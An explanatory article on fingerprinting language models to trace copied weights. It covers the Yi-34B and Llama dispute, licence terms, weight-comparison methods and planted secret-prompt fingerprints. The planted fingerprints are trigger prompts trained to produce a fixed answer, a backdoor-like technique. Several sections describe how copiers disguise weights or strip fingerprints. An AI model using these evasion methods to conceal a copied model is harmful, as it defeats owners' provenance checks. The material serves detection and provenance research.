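# Fingerprinting language models to trace copied weights

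## What can be copied from a model, and the Yi and Llama dispute

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of it. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and stored in matrices. Some developers publish their models' weights online. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, usually under a licence, train it further and release the result under a new name. Fingerprinting is the attempt to detect such reuse. A fingerprint is a measurable feature that a derived model shares with its base model (the one whose weights it started from) and that independently trained models lack.

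Two public disputes have made the subject known outside research. In 2023, critics linked Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, to Meta's Llama, and in 2025 others linked Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE to Alibaba's Qwen. The Yi dispute was almost entirely about the model's design, and much of the confusion came from treating the design and the weights as the same thing.

### The parts of a model

A model takes in text through its tokenizer, a file of rules that splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each one a numeric ID. Yi-34B's tokenizer has 64,000 tokens and splits every number into single digits, according to 01.AI's technical report *Yi* (2024).

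The architecture is the design. It fixes how many matrices a model has, their shapes and how the program combines them, and it contains no learned numbers. Almost every current language model is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and sends that list through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, the step in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. Attention uses four weight matrices. If x is the list for one token, the layer first computes a query, a key and a value:

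q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x

The layer calculates how much token i should draw on token j by multiplying q_i and k_j entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the lists' length. It converts token i's scores into shares that sum to 1, multiplies each v_j by its share and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the model's width. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. In grouped-query attention, a variant that uses less memory, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which makes W_K and W_V smaller than W_Q. Many fingerprinting methods compare W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O.

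The attention step is followed by a feed-forward network, a few larger matrices that process each token separately. A short list of normalisation weights rescales the numbers before each of the two steps. These lists make up a tiny fraction of a model's weights, but the Yi dispute began with their names.

Inference code, which runs a finished model, is usually public, but training code and data usually are not. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, noted in a blog post on the Yi case that Meta disclosed almost nothing about Llama 2's data and did not release its training code. A developer who wants to build on someone else's work can therefore take the design from published papers and download the tokenizer and inference code. These save little money compared with copying the weights, which spares the developer the expense of the training run. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and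 colleagues, 2024) uses the common estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 34 billion weights trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, the figures 01.AI gives for Yi-34B, that is about 6 × 10²³ operations.

### Making one model from another

The cheapest way to derive a model is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model a little more on a small set of examples, often to make it answer as a chat assistant. 01.AI made Yi-34B-Chat from its own base model with fewer than 10,000 dialogues. The run had 300 steps of 64 sequences, each at most 4,096 tokens long. It therefore covered fewer than 80 million tokens, about 1/40,000 of the original training, and left the weights nearly unchanged.

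Continued pretraining changes the weights more, because the developer resumes large-scale training on new text, sometimes for hundreds of billions of tokens. 01.AI trained Yi-9B this way from Yi-6B, using 0.8 trillion more tokens. It also used depth upscaling, which adds layers to a trained model before training resumes.

Some other methods also change the model's shape. In pruning, a developer deletes layers, attention heads or rows of matrices, then trains the smaller model to recover lost performance. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, which has several parallel sub-networks, or experts, and passes each token through only some of them. The developer copies the ordinary model's feed-forward weights into every expert and continues training. Merging averages the weights of two or more models, usually with a common base. Quantisation stores the same weights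 with fewer digits.

In distillation, which people often also call copying, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The developer does not copy any weights, so a test for inherited weights should be negative, though the practice may still breach a licence.

### What the licences require

Permissive licences require little beyond credit. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*, which many open-weight models use, anyone who redistributes a work or a derivative of it must include "a copy of this License", make modified files "carry prominent notices stating that You changed the files", and keep the source's "copyright, patent, trademark, and attribution notices". The licence does not limit the number of users or what the work may be used for. A company may therefore rename an Apache-licensed model and sell it, as long as the notices stay in place.

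Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is much stricter. Anyone who distributes the "Llama Materials" or derivative works of them must give the recipient a copy of the agreement and keep a notice that begins "Llama 2 is licensed under the LLAMA 2 Community License". Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and they may not use the materials or the model's output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Meta kept the notice, use policy and user threshold in its Llama 3.2 licence, and the notice and use policy also appear in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

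Most of these duties depend on whether the new model is a derivative work. Under the license terms, which a court may or may not enforce, a developer owes Meta notice for the weights only if the developer started from Llama's weights rather than random numbers. The definition of the Llama Materials complicates this because it covers "machine-learning model code" and "inference-enabling code" as well as the trained weights. That wording gave the critics their best legal argument in the Yi dispute.

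### The dispute over Yi-34B

The investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in June 2023. On 2 November the company released two base models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, under its own licence. Within days Eric Hartford, a researcher who posts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as ehartford, opened a discussion on the model's page. He thanked the team for an "excellent model" and observed that "Yi uses exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix.) The renamed tensors were the normalisation weights in each layer, which Llama's files call input_layernorm and post_attention_layernorm and Yi's called ln1 and ln2.

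Hartford asked 01.AI to switch to Llama's names because much existing software expected them and failed on Yi's. He predicted that otherwise the community would republish the model with the names changed. Another participant found that one popular program could run Yi once the names were changed, with no other modification. That participant noticed no other change to the architecture, though the tokenizer was new and its vocabulary was twice as large as Llama's.

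On 14 November Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, replied that the naming was "an oversight on our part". Lin wrote that the team had renamed things in the code during its training experiments and had not switched them back before release. 01.AI then changed the names without altering any weights. The resulting settings file, *Yi-34B / config.json*, labels the model as Llama-type and gives the same dimensions as a community version, chargoddard's *Yi-34B-Llama / config.json*.

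By then news outlets were covering the dispute. TechNode reported that 01.AI had told Chinese outlets that Yi's design was based on the proven structure of GPT. The South China Morning Post, in *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*, described Yi as "built on Meta Platforms' Llama system". It also reported the company's denial that it had meant to hide the model's source, and quoted Hartford's comment that models can share an architecture while "the data that they were trained with is completely different". In February 2024 the New York Times went further, writing that Lee's start-up had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". Taken literally, that means 01.AI continued pretraining from Llama's weights, which nobody had shown.

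On Hugging Face, the dispute turned to licences. A user called JosephusCheung argued that Llama's code is part of the Llama Materials, so any model that officially runs on it must either be a derivative of Llama or breach the ban on improving other models. If Yi was a derivative, 01.AI could no longer claim sole ownership of it and of everything others made from it. The opposing view in the thread was that Meta's licence covers the trained weights but not the published architecture. Someone from Hugging Face then pointed out that the company's widely used transformers library has its own implementation of Llama, which the company had deliberately kept outside Meta's licence, so adopting the library's names could not bring Yi under that licence. The 700-million-user clause, which also came up, was irrelevant because 01.AI was about a month old when Llama 2 came out.

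01.AI did reuse some code. In the *Yi* report, it states that its code "is based on LLaMA's implementation", without specifying whether that means Meta's version or Hugging Face's. The licence on the code depends on which version was used, but where the weights came from does not. When JosephusCheung asked 01.AI about this in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, the company answered that it had used the Llama architecture and that "Yi is not a derivative of Llama".

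### Why a shared design is weak evidence

EleutherAI published its rebuttal after the New York Times article. It explained that component names carry no meaning beyond letting one piece of software refer to another, and that naming mismatches are common in open releases, including its own early ones. It then traced the origins of the differences between Llama 2 and the 2017 Transformer. Google introduced the SwiGLU activation function in 2020, and the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced rotary position embeddings, which keep track of word order, in 2021. Several groups had proposed moving the normalisation step, and Google also developed grouped-query attention. Meta invented none of these, and 01.AI could have learned about all of them from published work without opening a Llama file.

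If nearly all developers choose the same design, finding it in two models barely changes the odds that one was copied from the other. For example, OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber have the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data. *FNF* (2026), which compares the activity inside two models as they process the same text, finds only weak correlation between either of them and Llama 2. Amber's correlation is the higher of the two, but it just reaches the threshold for weak, and some samples show no correspondence at all.

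The renaming is weak evidence either way. Someone hiding a copy might rename tensors, but this would hide little, because the numbers stay the same and a reader can tell what each tensor does from the program that loads it.

Shapes are more informative than names because one model's matrices don't fit into a model of a different size. The larger Llama models available by November 2023 compare with Yi-34B as follows.

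| Model | Layers | Width | Query heads | Key-value heads | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 60 | 7,168 | 56 | 8 | 64,000 |
| LLaMA 33B (first generation) | 60 | 6,656 | 52 | 52 | 32,000 |
| Code Llama 34B | 48 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |

No released Llama had both the layer count and the matrix sizes of Yi-34B, so 01.AI could not simply have taken a Llama, renamed two tensors and trained it further. Code Llama 34B is the obvious candidate by size, and the upload history of its *CodeLlama-34b-hf / config.json* (2023) shows that its weights were on Hugging Face on 24 August, ten weeks before Yi. But its W_Q matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, while Yi-34B's is 7,168 by 7,168. The first-generation Llama 33B has the same 60 layers as Yi-34B, but its width is smaller.

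Yi-34B could in principle have been made by pruning Llama 2 70B, because all its dimensions except the vocabulary are equal or smaller, and developers do replace vocabularies. Yi-6B matches Llama 2 7B more closely than Yi-34B matches Llama 2 70B. Both smaller models have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 query heads, but Yi-6B has 4 key-value heads while Llama 2 7B has 32.

Training records are evidence against these more elaborate routes, at least for the 34B model. Yang and colleagues tested copies of Yi-34B saved during training on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing earns about 25%. The model scored 27.9% after 47 billion tokens, 24.7% after 102 billion, 38.4% after 149 billion, 61.1% after 952 billion and 71.5% after 3 trillion. OpenLLaMA-7B also started near chance. A model that began with Llama's weights would normally show some of Llama's knowledge early on, even if the weights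 had been crudely altered. This evidence is weaker because several of the paper's authors also worked on the Yi report, and outsiders have to trust that the saved copies are labelled correctly.

Comparing the weights directly would give better evidence than any of this, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Yi-34B and a Llama model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, scoring Yi-1.5-9B against LLaMA-3.1-8B at 0.0003. Related pairs in its test score at least 0.97 and unrelated pairs at most 0.23, so this is very strong evidence that the two models are unrelated. However, both date from 2024, and neither was the subject of the accusation. 01.AI's account of training from scratch is much more likely than the accusation given the public evidence, but that evidence is circumstantial, even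 though a direct test was possible.

That test was possible because both models' weights could be downloaded. An investigator with both sets of weights can compare their matrices directly, though it is hard to account for further training, changed shapes and deliberate rearrangement. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell only access. Anyone who suspects that such a service runs on a copied model has to send it prompts and look for traces of the base model in the answers.

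## Comparing the weights of two models

The simplest way to compare two models is to write out each one's weights as a single list of several billion numbers and measure whether the two lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the square root of a · a. A result of 1, or 100%, means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

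*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to compare other models with LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first generation of models. Ten models that other developers had made from LLaMA-7B scored between 99.5% and 99.9%, even though two of them had been further pretrained in Chinese. Four independently trained models of the same size, including Meta's own Llama 2 7B, scored between 0.3% and 1.5%.

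The scores differ so much because each training run starts from different random numbers. Two random lists of billions of numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, and separate training runs do little to align them. Within a single run, the direction of the weights gradually settles. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model of 350 million weights and compared copies saved 50,000 steps apart. The similarity was 56% early in the run and 94% at the end. Fine-tuning starts from settled weights and is much shorter, so it barely changes their direction.

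A copier might try to change the direction of the weights on purpose. To test how this would affect performance, HuRef repeated the fine-tuning that had turned LLaMA-7B into Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, but added a penalty for similarity to the original weights. Alpaca averages 62.5% on eight standard benchmarks. The average fell to 40.3% when similarity was pushed down to 97%, and to 33.4%, about the score expected from guessing, when it was pushed down to 87%. HuRef treats this as evidence that a model can't keep its abilities without keeping its direction. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that adding such a penalty during a short fine-tuning run wrecks the model. A copier can change the direction much more easily by another method, without losing any performance.

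### Rearranging the weights

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output. HuRef writes each token's list as a row, so that q = x W_Q rather than W_Q x. Before scaling, the attention score between tokens i and j is then

q_i · k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T

where T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The score depends only on the product W_Q W_K^T. A copier can therefore pick any invertible matrix C, replace W_Q with W_Q C, and replace W_K with W_K C^(-T), where C^(-T) is the inverse of C with rows and columns swapped:

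(W_Q C)(W_K C^(-T))^T = W_Q C C^(-1) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

In a small example, W_Q and W_K are both the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and C is the swap matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The swap matrix is its own inverse and its own transpose, so W_Q C and W_K C^(-T) both equal C. As lists, each original matrix is (1, 0, 0, 1) and each new one is (0, 1, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0, as if they were unrelated. But the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix is still the identity. For tokens (2, 1) and (1, 3), the original score is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. After the swap, the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), and the score is still 5.

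(HuRef prints the rule once with C^(-1), which preserves the product only when C is symmetric, and later in the correct form. The swap matrix is symmetric, so it hides the misprint.)

Llama and many newer models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and a swap would interfere with this rotation. A quarter turn, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), would avoid this problem and, like the swap, has a cosine of 0 with the identity.

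The same trick works on W_V and W_O. A copier can also reorder the hidden units of a feed-forward network, which are the intermediate numbers between its matrices, or reorder the positions in the model's width, provided that every other matrix follows suit. To get round all of this, Zeng and colleagues compare three invariant terms, products in which the rearrangements cancel out:

M_a = X W_Q W_K^T X^T

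M_b = X W_V W_O X^T

M_f = X W_1 W_2 X^T

W_1 and W_2 are the feed-forward matrices. X holds the embeddings of some chosen tokens, one per row. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the first layer. C cancels inside W_Q W_K^T, the order of the hidden units cancels inside W_1 W_2, and the order of the width dimensions cancels between X and the matrix next to it.

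The tokens in X should be ones whose embeddings later training hardly changes. HuRef tokenizes a large standard corpus, discards tokens that never appear (which removes most tokens that a later developer added) and keeps the rarest of the rest. With 4,096 tokens, each term is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whatever the size of the model. The comparison needs only the terms from the last two layers.

On this measure, most models derived from LLaMA-7B still scored above 99%, though BiLLa, which was further pretrained in a new language, scored 82.6%. The team also trained four small models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. No pair scored above 2.4%, so training on the same data does not produce a match.

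Among 28 larger models that HuRef counts as independently trained, the average score was 0.38%, but OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, both from Meta, scored 46% with each other. Their shapes differ, so neither can be a plain fine-tune of the other. The paper doesn't explain the result. A shared random seed is one possible cause.

HuRef also has a scheme for developers who won't publish their weights. A small neural network converts the invariant terms into a vector, and an image generator turns the vector into a picture of a dog, so that similar terms produce similar dogs. Seventy-two volunteers matched derived models to their base models with 94.7% accuracy by comparing the pictures. The developer also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the picture came from the weights the developer has committed to, without revealing anything else about them. The scheme requires the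 developer's cooperation, and a developer who has copied weights has little reason to cooperate.

### Testing for independent training

HuRef claims that its list covers every rearrangement that preserves both the architecture and the output. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found other such rearrangements that hide a derived model from HuRef. They also addressed a more basic problem, that a similarity score doesn't come with an error rate. Their test checks whether two models started from independent random weights. Models that did so count as independent even if they share all their training data or one is distilled from the other.

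The test relies on the fact that hidden units have no natural order. The random starting weights treat all of them alike, and so do the usual training algorithms. If someone had shuffled the hidden units before training, the result would have been the same model with its units shuffled. Every ordering of a finished model A was therefore equally likely. If model B is unrelated to A, the real A should be no more similar to B than shuffled copies of A are. An investigator makes T shuffled copies and calculates

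p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and unrelated models get a value that low 1% of the time. This holds for any measure of similarity and any training data.

The guarantee holds as long as the training of at least one of the two models did not treat hidden units differently according to their position, for example by giving some of them a higher learning rate. A developer whose own model meets this condition can therefore test a suspect model against it without trusting anything the suspect's maker says. However, a copier who shuffles the hidden units before release makes the copy look just like one of the shuffled versions used in the test, which produces a high p-value. A high p-value therefore does not rule out copying, though a low one is strong evidence of a common origin.

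Making thousands of shuffled copies is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. It matches each hidden unit of A one to one with a similar unit of B, then checks whether the matched units come in the same order in both models (unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on). They ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs got extremely small p-values, including the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma had trained on 750 billion more tokens. OpenLLaMA and Amber, which share Llama 2's architecture but not its weights, each got a p-value of 0.36 against it, which is not significant. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

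A second version of the test works even if the hidden units have been shuffled. In most current models the feed-forward network has two input matrices, gate and up, and multiplies their outputs entry by entry. Any shuffle that preserves the model's output apparently has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The investigator pairs the two models' hidden units once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs, then checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models they do, whatever the order of the units. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It still recognised a Llama 2 fine-tune whichever one of its feed-forward networks the team retrained from scratch.

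As a harder check for false positives, the team trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data from different starting weights. At four points in training, the shuffle-resistant test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last is low, but four independent tests of unrelated models would include a value that low about 10% of the time. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used for Llama 2, so the check is only weak evidence about how the test behaves on two fully trained models.

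The second version can compare individual layers, so it is useful for pruned models. Meta disclosed that it had pruned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B from Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 3B model's 28 layers with each of the 8B model's 32 and counted a result below 0.0001 as a match. Chance alone would produce about 0.1 matches in these 896 comparisons. From the matches, they identified the layers Meta had probably kept. They also found that, in the first layer, Meta had selected the 8,192 remaining hidden units from across the original 14,336 rather than taking the first 8,192. The same comparison could test whether 01.AI pruned Yi-34B from Llama 2 70B, a possibility that the models' shapes alone can't rule out.

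None of these tests shows who copied whom. Two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor look the same as a parent and its child, so an accuser also needs release dates or other records.

### AWM

HuRef's first author later co-wrote *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for models that have changed more drastically. The method uses only the embeddings and the W_Q and W_K matrices, and the comparison takes under 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

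1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain and take their embeddings from each model. About 100 shared tokens are enough.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every position in A's embeddings and every position in B's. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing up two sets, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. This undoes any reordering of the width.
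3. Where a pair has a negative similarity, flip the sign of that position.
4. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to A's W_Q and W_K. Compare them with B's layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), and average the results. If the models have different numbers of layers, pair up the layers first.

CKA is unaffected by the rotations that a copier can apply to W_Q and W_K. For a matrix X, it builds the table X X^T, which contains the dot product of every pair of rows. Rotating X by a matrix U leaves the table unchanged, because (XU)(XU)^T = X U U^T X^T = X X^T. CKA then measures how closely the two models' tables agree, ignoring overall scale. AWM uses an unbiased version, which corrects for the similarity that unrelated matrices show by chance. Without this correction, the gap between related and unrelated pairs, measured in standard deviations, shrinks to about a twentieth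 of its size.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs, ten for each of six ways of changing a model, and 90 unrelated pairs. They set each method's threshold to allow at most 1% false positives. Since 1% of 90 is less than one, a related pair counted as found only if it scored higher than all 90 unrelated pairs. The table gives the percentage of related pairs that each method found.

| Change to the base model | AWM | HuRef | Plain cosine | REEF |
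|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Upcycling | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining | 100 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Pruning | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| All 60 pairs | 100 | 87 | 43 | 30 |

HuRef performs worst on models that have undergone heavy continued pretraining. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training Qwen2.5-7B on 5.5 trillion more tokens, and HuRef's score for that pair was indistinguishable from the scores of unrelated models. The method that featured in the Pangu dispute, which is based on the standard deviations of attention matrices, found 75% of the related pairs.

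REEF, a method from 2025, compares the models' internal activations rather than their weights, but it is prone to false positives. Unrelated pairs scored an average of 42% among the 7-billion-weight models and 47% among the 13-billion ones, and Llama 2 7B scored 95% against the unrelated OpenLLaMA. Models trained on similar text probably organise it in similar ways, even when their weights have nothing in common. These figures come from the makers of a competing method, but a threshold high enough to rule out OpenLLaMA would miss many real copies.

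### What a perfect score is worth

AWM's perfect result should be discounted somewhat. The people who developed AWM also built the benchmark, and the related pairs are less varied than their number suggests, since seven of the ten upcycled models come from one project, LLaMA-MoE. One related pair also scores close to the unrelated ones. The paper gives each related pair's distance from the average unrelated pair in standard deviations. Converted back into similarity scores, these distances put 59 of the 60 related pairs at about 30% or higher, but Llama 3.2 1B scores only about 4% against the 8B model. The highest-scoring unrelated pair is at 1.5%.

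The small number of unrelated pairs is a bigger limitation. If a test makes no errors in 90 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). But these trials weren't independent, because the 90 pairs came from 20 models, ten of each size, and each model appears in nine pairs. Twenty models make only ten pairs with no model in common, and with zero errors in ten trials, the true error rate could be as high as 26%.

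The true rate is probably far lower than either figure, because there is good reason to expect independent models to score near zero, and all 90 pairs did. A score of 90% is very hard to explain without shared weights. Not knowing the error rate matters more for scores of a few per cent, where a heavily pruned copy might fall. It also matters for models of different sizes from one developer, like the two OPT models that HuRef scored at 46%. AWM's benchmark has no unrelated pairs of that kind.

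### Spectral methods

Some newer methods avoid matching positions altogether. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, summarise each weight matrix W by the eigenvalues of W^T W, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They take the largest half of the eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_k, and the next one below them, λ_0, and calculate

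α = 1 + k / (ln(λ_1/λ_0) + ... + ln(λ_k/λ_0))

Reordering or rotating a matrix leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. Scaling it multiplies them all by the same factor, which cancels in the ratios used to compute α. A standard Transformer has seven such matrices per layer, so 224 values of α describe a 32-layer model. To compare two models, the method checks whether α rises and falls in the same order through their layers. Comparing so few numbers makes it practical to search hundreds of models for a likely parent.

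Spectral methods can also handle rotation of a model's width, a disguise that AWM misses. A copier can multiply each layer's normalisation weights into the matrices that follow and set those weights to 1. The model then gives the same output under any rotation of its width. AWM's matching step assumes that a copier can only reorder, flip and rescale the positions in the width, because the normalisation weights would interfere with any other change. A rotation mixes the positions, so no one-to-one pairing can recover them. The eigenvalues still match the original model's, as long as the investigator first folds that model's normalisation weights into its matrices in the same way.

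Reducing a matrix to one number has drawbacks, though. A copier can still change the eigenvalues of W_V and W_O by choosing a C that stretches as well as rotates. Zhang and colleagues also use their signatures to predict benchmark scores, which suggests that the signatures partly reflect training quality, which unrelated models can share. The spectral method that scored Yi-1.5-9B against LLaMA-3.1-8B left a wide gap between related and unrelated pairs in its own test. Nobody has yet run both this method and AWM on the same large set of unrelated models, which would be needed to estimate their false-positive rates reliably.

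## Identifying a model from its answers

None of these weight comparisons work when a company offers a model only as a service, so an investigator has to rely on the model's answers. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes identification easier. The owner of a base model can prepare for this by training a secret answer into the model before release. Otherwise, the owner has to look for habits that the suspect model shares with the base model.

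### Planting a secret answer

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each prompt contains a different random string, drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. Users are unlikely to type such a prompt by accident. The training set has at most 60 examples: the ten secret pairs and 50 ordinary instructions, which keep the model from producing nonsense on other prompts.

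In the full fine-tuning variant, the owner updates all the weights, and can then check a suspect model with only the secret prompts and access to the service. In the adapter variant, the owner updates only the embeddings and a small extra network (the adapter), which stays private. To check a suspect, the owner combines the suspect's embeddings with the adapter and the rest of the originally published weights, then sees whether the combined model gives the secret answer. This doesn't work on a service, because the owner needs the suspect's embeddings.

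The team planted fingerprints in 11 models and fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction and chat data, which produced 51 derived models. With the adapter variant, every secret answer survived in all 51. With full fine-tuning, the average survival rate ranged from 32% to 78%, depending on the base model. A more detailed prompt, laid out as a dialogue, worked much better in a smaller test with four base models, where every secret answer survived in 11 of 12 derived models and 75% survived in the other. The evidence for services comes from this smaller test, not from the adapter result on all 11 models.

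On average across 24 tasks, the adapter variant barely changed normal performance, and the improved full fine-tuning variant slightly raised it. Xiong, Wu and colleagues, a competing group, found in *iSeal* that the fingerprint cut Mistral 7B's score on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, from 64% to 49%. The choice of variant may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning with their simpler prompt hurt performance.

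### How often matches happen by accident

An unrelated model might give a secret answer by chance. If it matches each of n prompts with probability p, and the matches are independent, the probability of at least m matches is

P = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = m to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. With ten prompts and p = 1%, three or more matches occur by accident about once in 8,800 tests. Two or more occur about once in 230 tests, and four or more about once in 500,000. An owner who checks many services has to allow for that too. With a threshold of three matches, checking 1,000 unrelated services carries an 11% risk of at least one false alarm.

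All these figures assume that matches are independent, which is doubtful when ten similar prompts share one answer. Suppose that 1% of unrelated models respond to any garbled Japanese text with the word for hedgehog, and the rest never do. The chance that an unrelated model matches is then 1% for each prompt, but also 1% for all ten together. The real chance of that particular answer is probably far below 1%, but ten matches on ten different answers would still be much better evidence.

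### False claims of ownership

Matching answers are also weak evidence if the accuser could have selected them after querying the model. Someone could send a rival's model thousands of odd prompts, pick ten of the answers and present them as a fingerprint planted years ago. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) try to prevent this in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* by using a cryptographic hash function to determine the answers, so that the owner can't choose them. The function turns any text into a number, and the only way to get a particular number is to try different texts until one produces it.

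1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, the owner hashes the question together with the whole set of questions and the list of answers.
3. The last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, picks the answer.
4. The owner trains the model to give these answers.

Anyone can repeat the calculation later. Changing one question changes the assigned answers to all ten, so a forger's ten questions have at most a 1 in 256^10 chance of all being assigned answers the model already gives.

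The scheme, however, accepts two matches out of ten as proof. Models without the fingerprint gave the assigned answers less than once in 1,000 tries, which puts the chance of an accidental pass at 4.48 in 100,000, again assuming independence. That rate applies to an honest owner who tests once, but a forger can try many times. The forger could collect ten questions that the model already answers with phrases from the list, then keep rewording one of them, since each rewording redraws the assigned answers for all ten. Two matches would turn up after about 2,000 attempts on average, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Russinovich and colleagues would settle rival claims by checking who can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version, but a forger who worked from that version would pass. Owners could prevent this by registering their questions before releasing the model.

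### Using up the secrets

An owner who tests a service reveals the secret prompts to the company that runs it, which can then block them and warn others. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) assume that each prompt is useless after one check, so they plant thousands. They put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Earlier designs that paired ordinary English questions with random answers noticeably damaged a model's performance beyond 256 fingerprints.

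The planted answers do less damage because they are unusual but sensible. For each question, the method ranks the possible next tokens by probability and excludes the top ones that together make up 80% of the total probability. It then picks one of the next three at random. A question about Germany's official language might get "Deutsch" instead of "German". More than 60% of 8,192 planted answers survived fine-tuning on a standard instruction dataset.

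The random choice also solves the independence problem. Whatever an unrelated model tends to say, it can't match a secret choice among k tokens with a probability above 1/k, and the owner makes each choice separately. For M prompts and a threshold of m matches, this gives

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, requiring 60 matches out of 100 keeps the false-positive rate below one in a million. Requiring six out of ten only guarantees a rate below 24% by the same formula. If each check uses 100 prompts, 8,192 fingerprints would last for 81 checks.

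### Removing a planted fingerprint

A company running a copied model can retrain it or change its answers, and the early fingerprints break easily under both. Many services put a standing instruction before each user's prompt. When Russinovich and colleagues told a model carrying Xu and colleagues' fingerprint to be courteous, the probability of the secret answer fell below 4%. Chain and Hash includes many such instructions in its training, and the probability stayed above 99% with random-token questions and averaged 83% with ordinary English questions. Using another model to rewrite every answer is expensive for the company, but it weakened the fingerprint more, leaving two matches out of ten, exactly the number the scheme requires.

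Retraining is a bigger threat once a prompt has leaked, for example in a lawsuit. When Xiong and colleagues trained models to forget a single revealed prompt and answer, the success rate of Xu and colleagues' fingerprint collapsed within a few rounds. Deleting words from the answers also defeated it, because the check requires an exact match.

iSeal, a method by Xiong and colleagues, keeps part of the secret outside the model. A small network, generated from a secret key, turns a passage of text into an encoded prompt, and the owner trains the model to reconstruct the passage. The model can forget one example without losing this general ability. The check measures similarity instead of requiring an exact match, and an error-correcting code repairs altered answers. The researchers claim 100% success on 12 models against more than ten attacks.

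The claim depends on a trusted registry that issues the keys and passages, and on a trusted judge who runs the test. The encoded prompts are not natural language, so a company could refuse to answer anything that looks like them. iSeal also lowered Mistral 7B's SuperGLUE score from 64% to 55%.

### Looking for inherited habits

Planting a fingerprint can't help with models that are already public. The simplest alternative is to check how often two models continue a text in the same way. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random short prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent, and compare only the first token of each answer. They count the suspect as derived only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with each of several unrelated control models. On more than 600 models, the test found 80–90%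 of the true parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Similar training data is one likely cause of the false matches, and a control model trained on different data won't reveal it.

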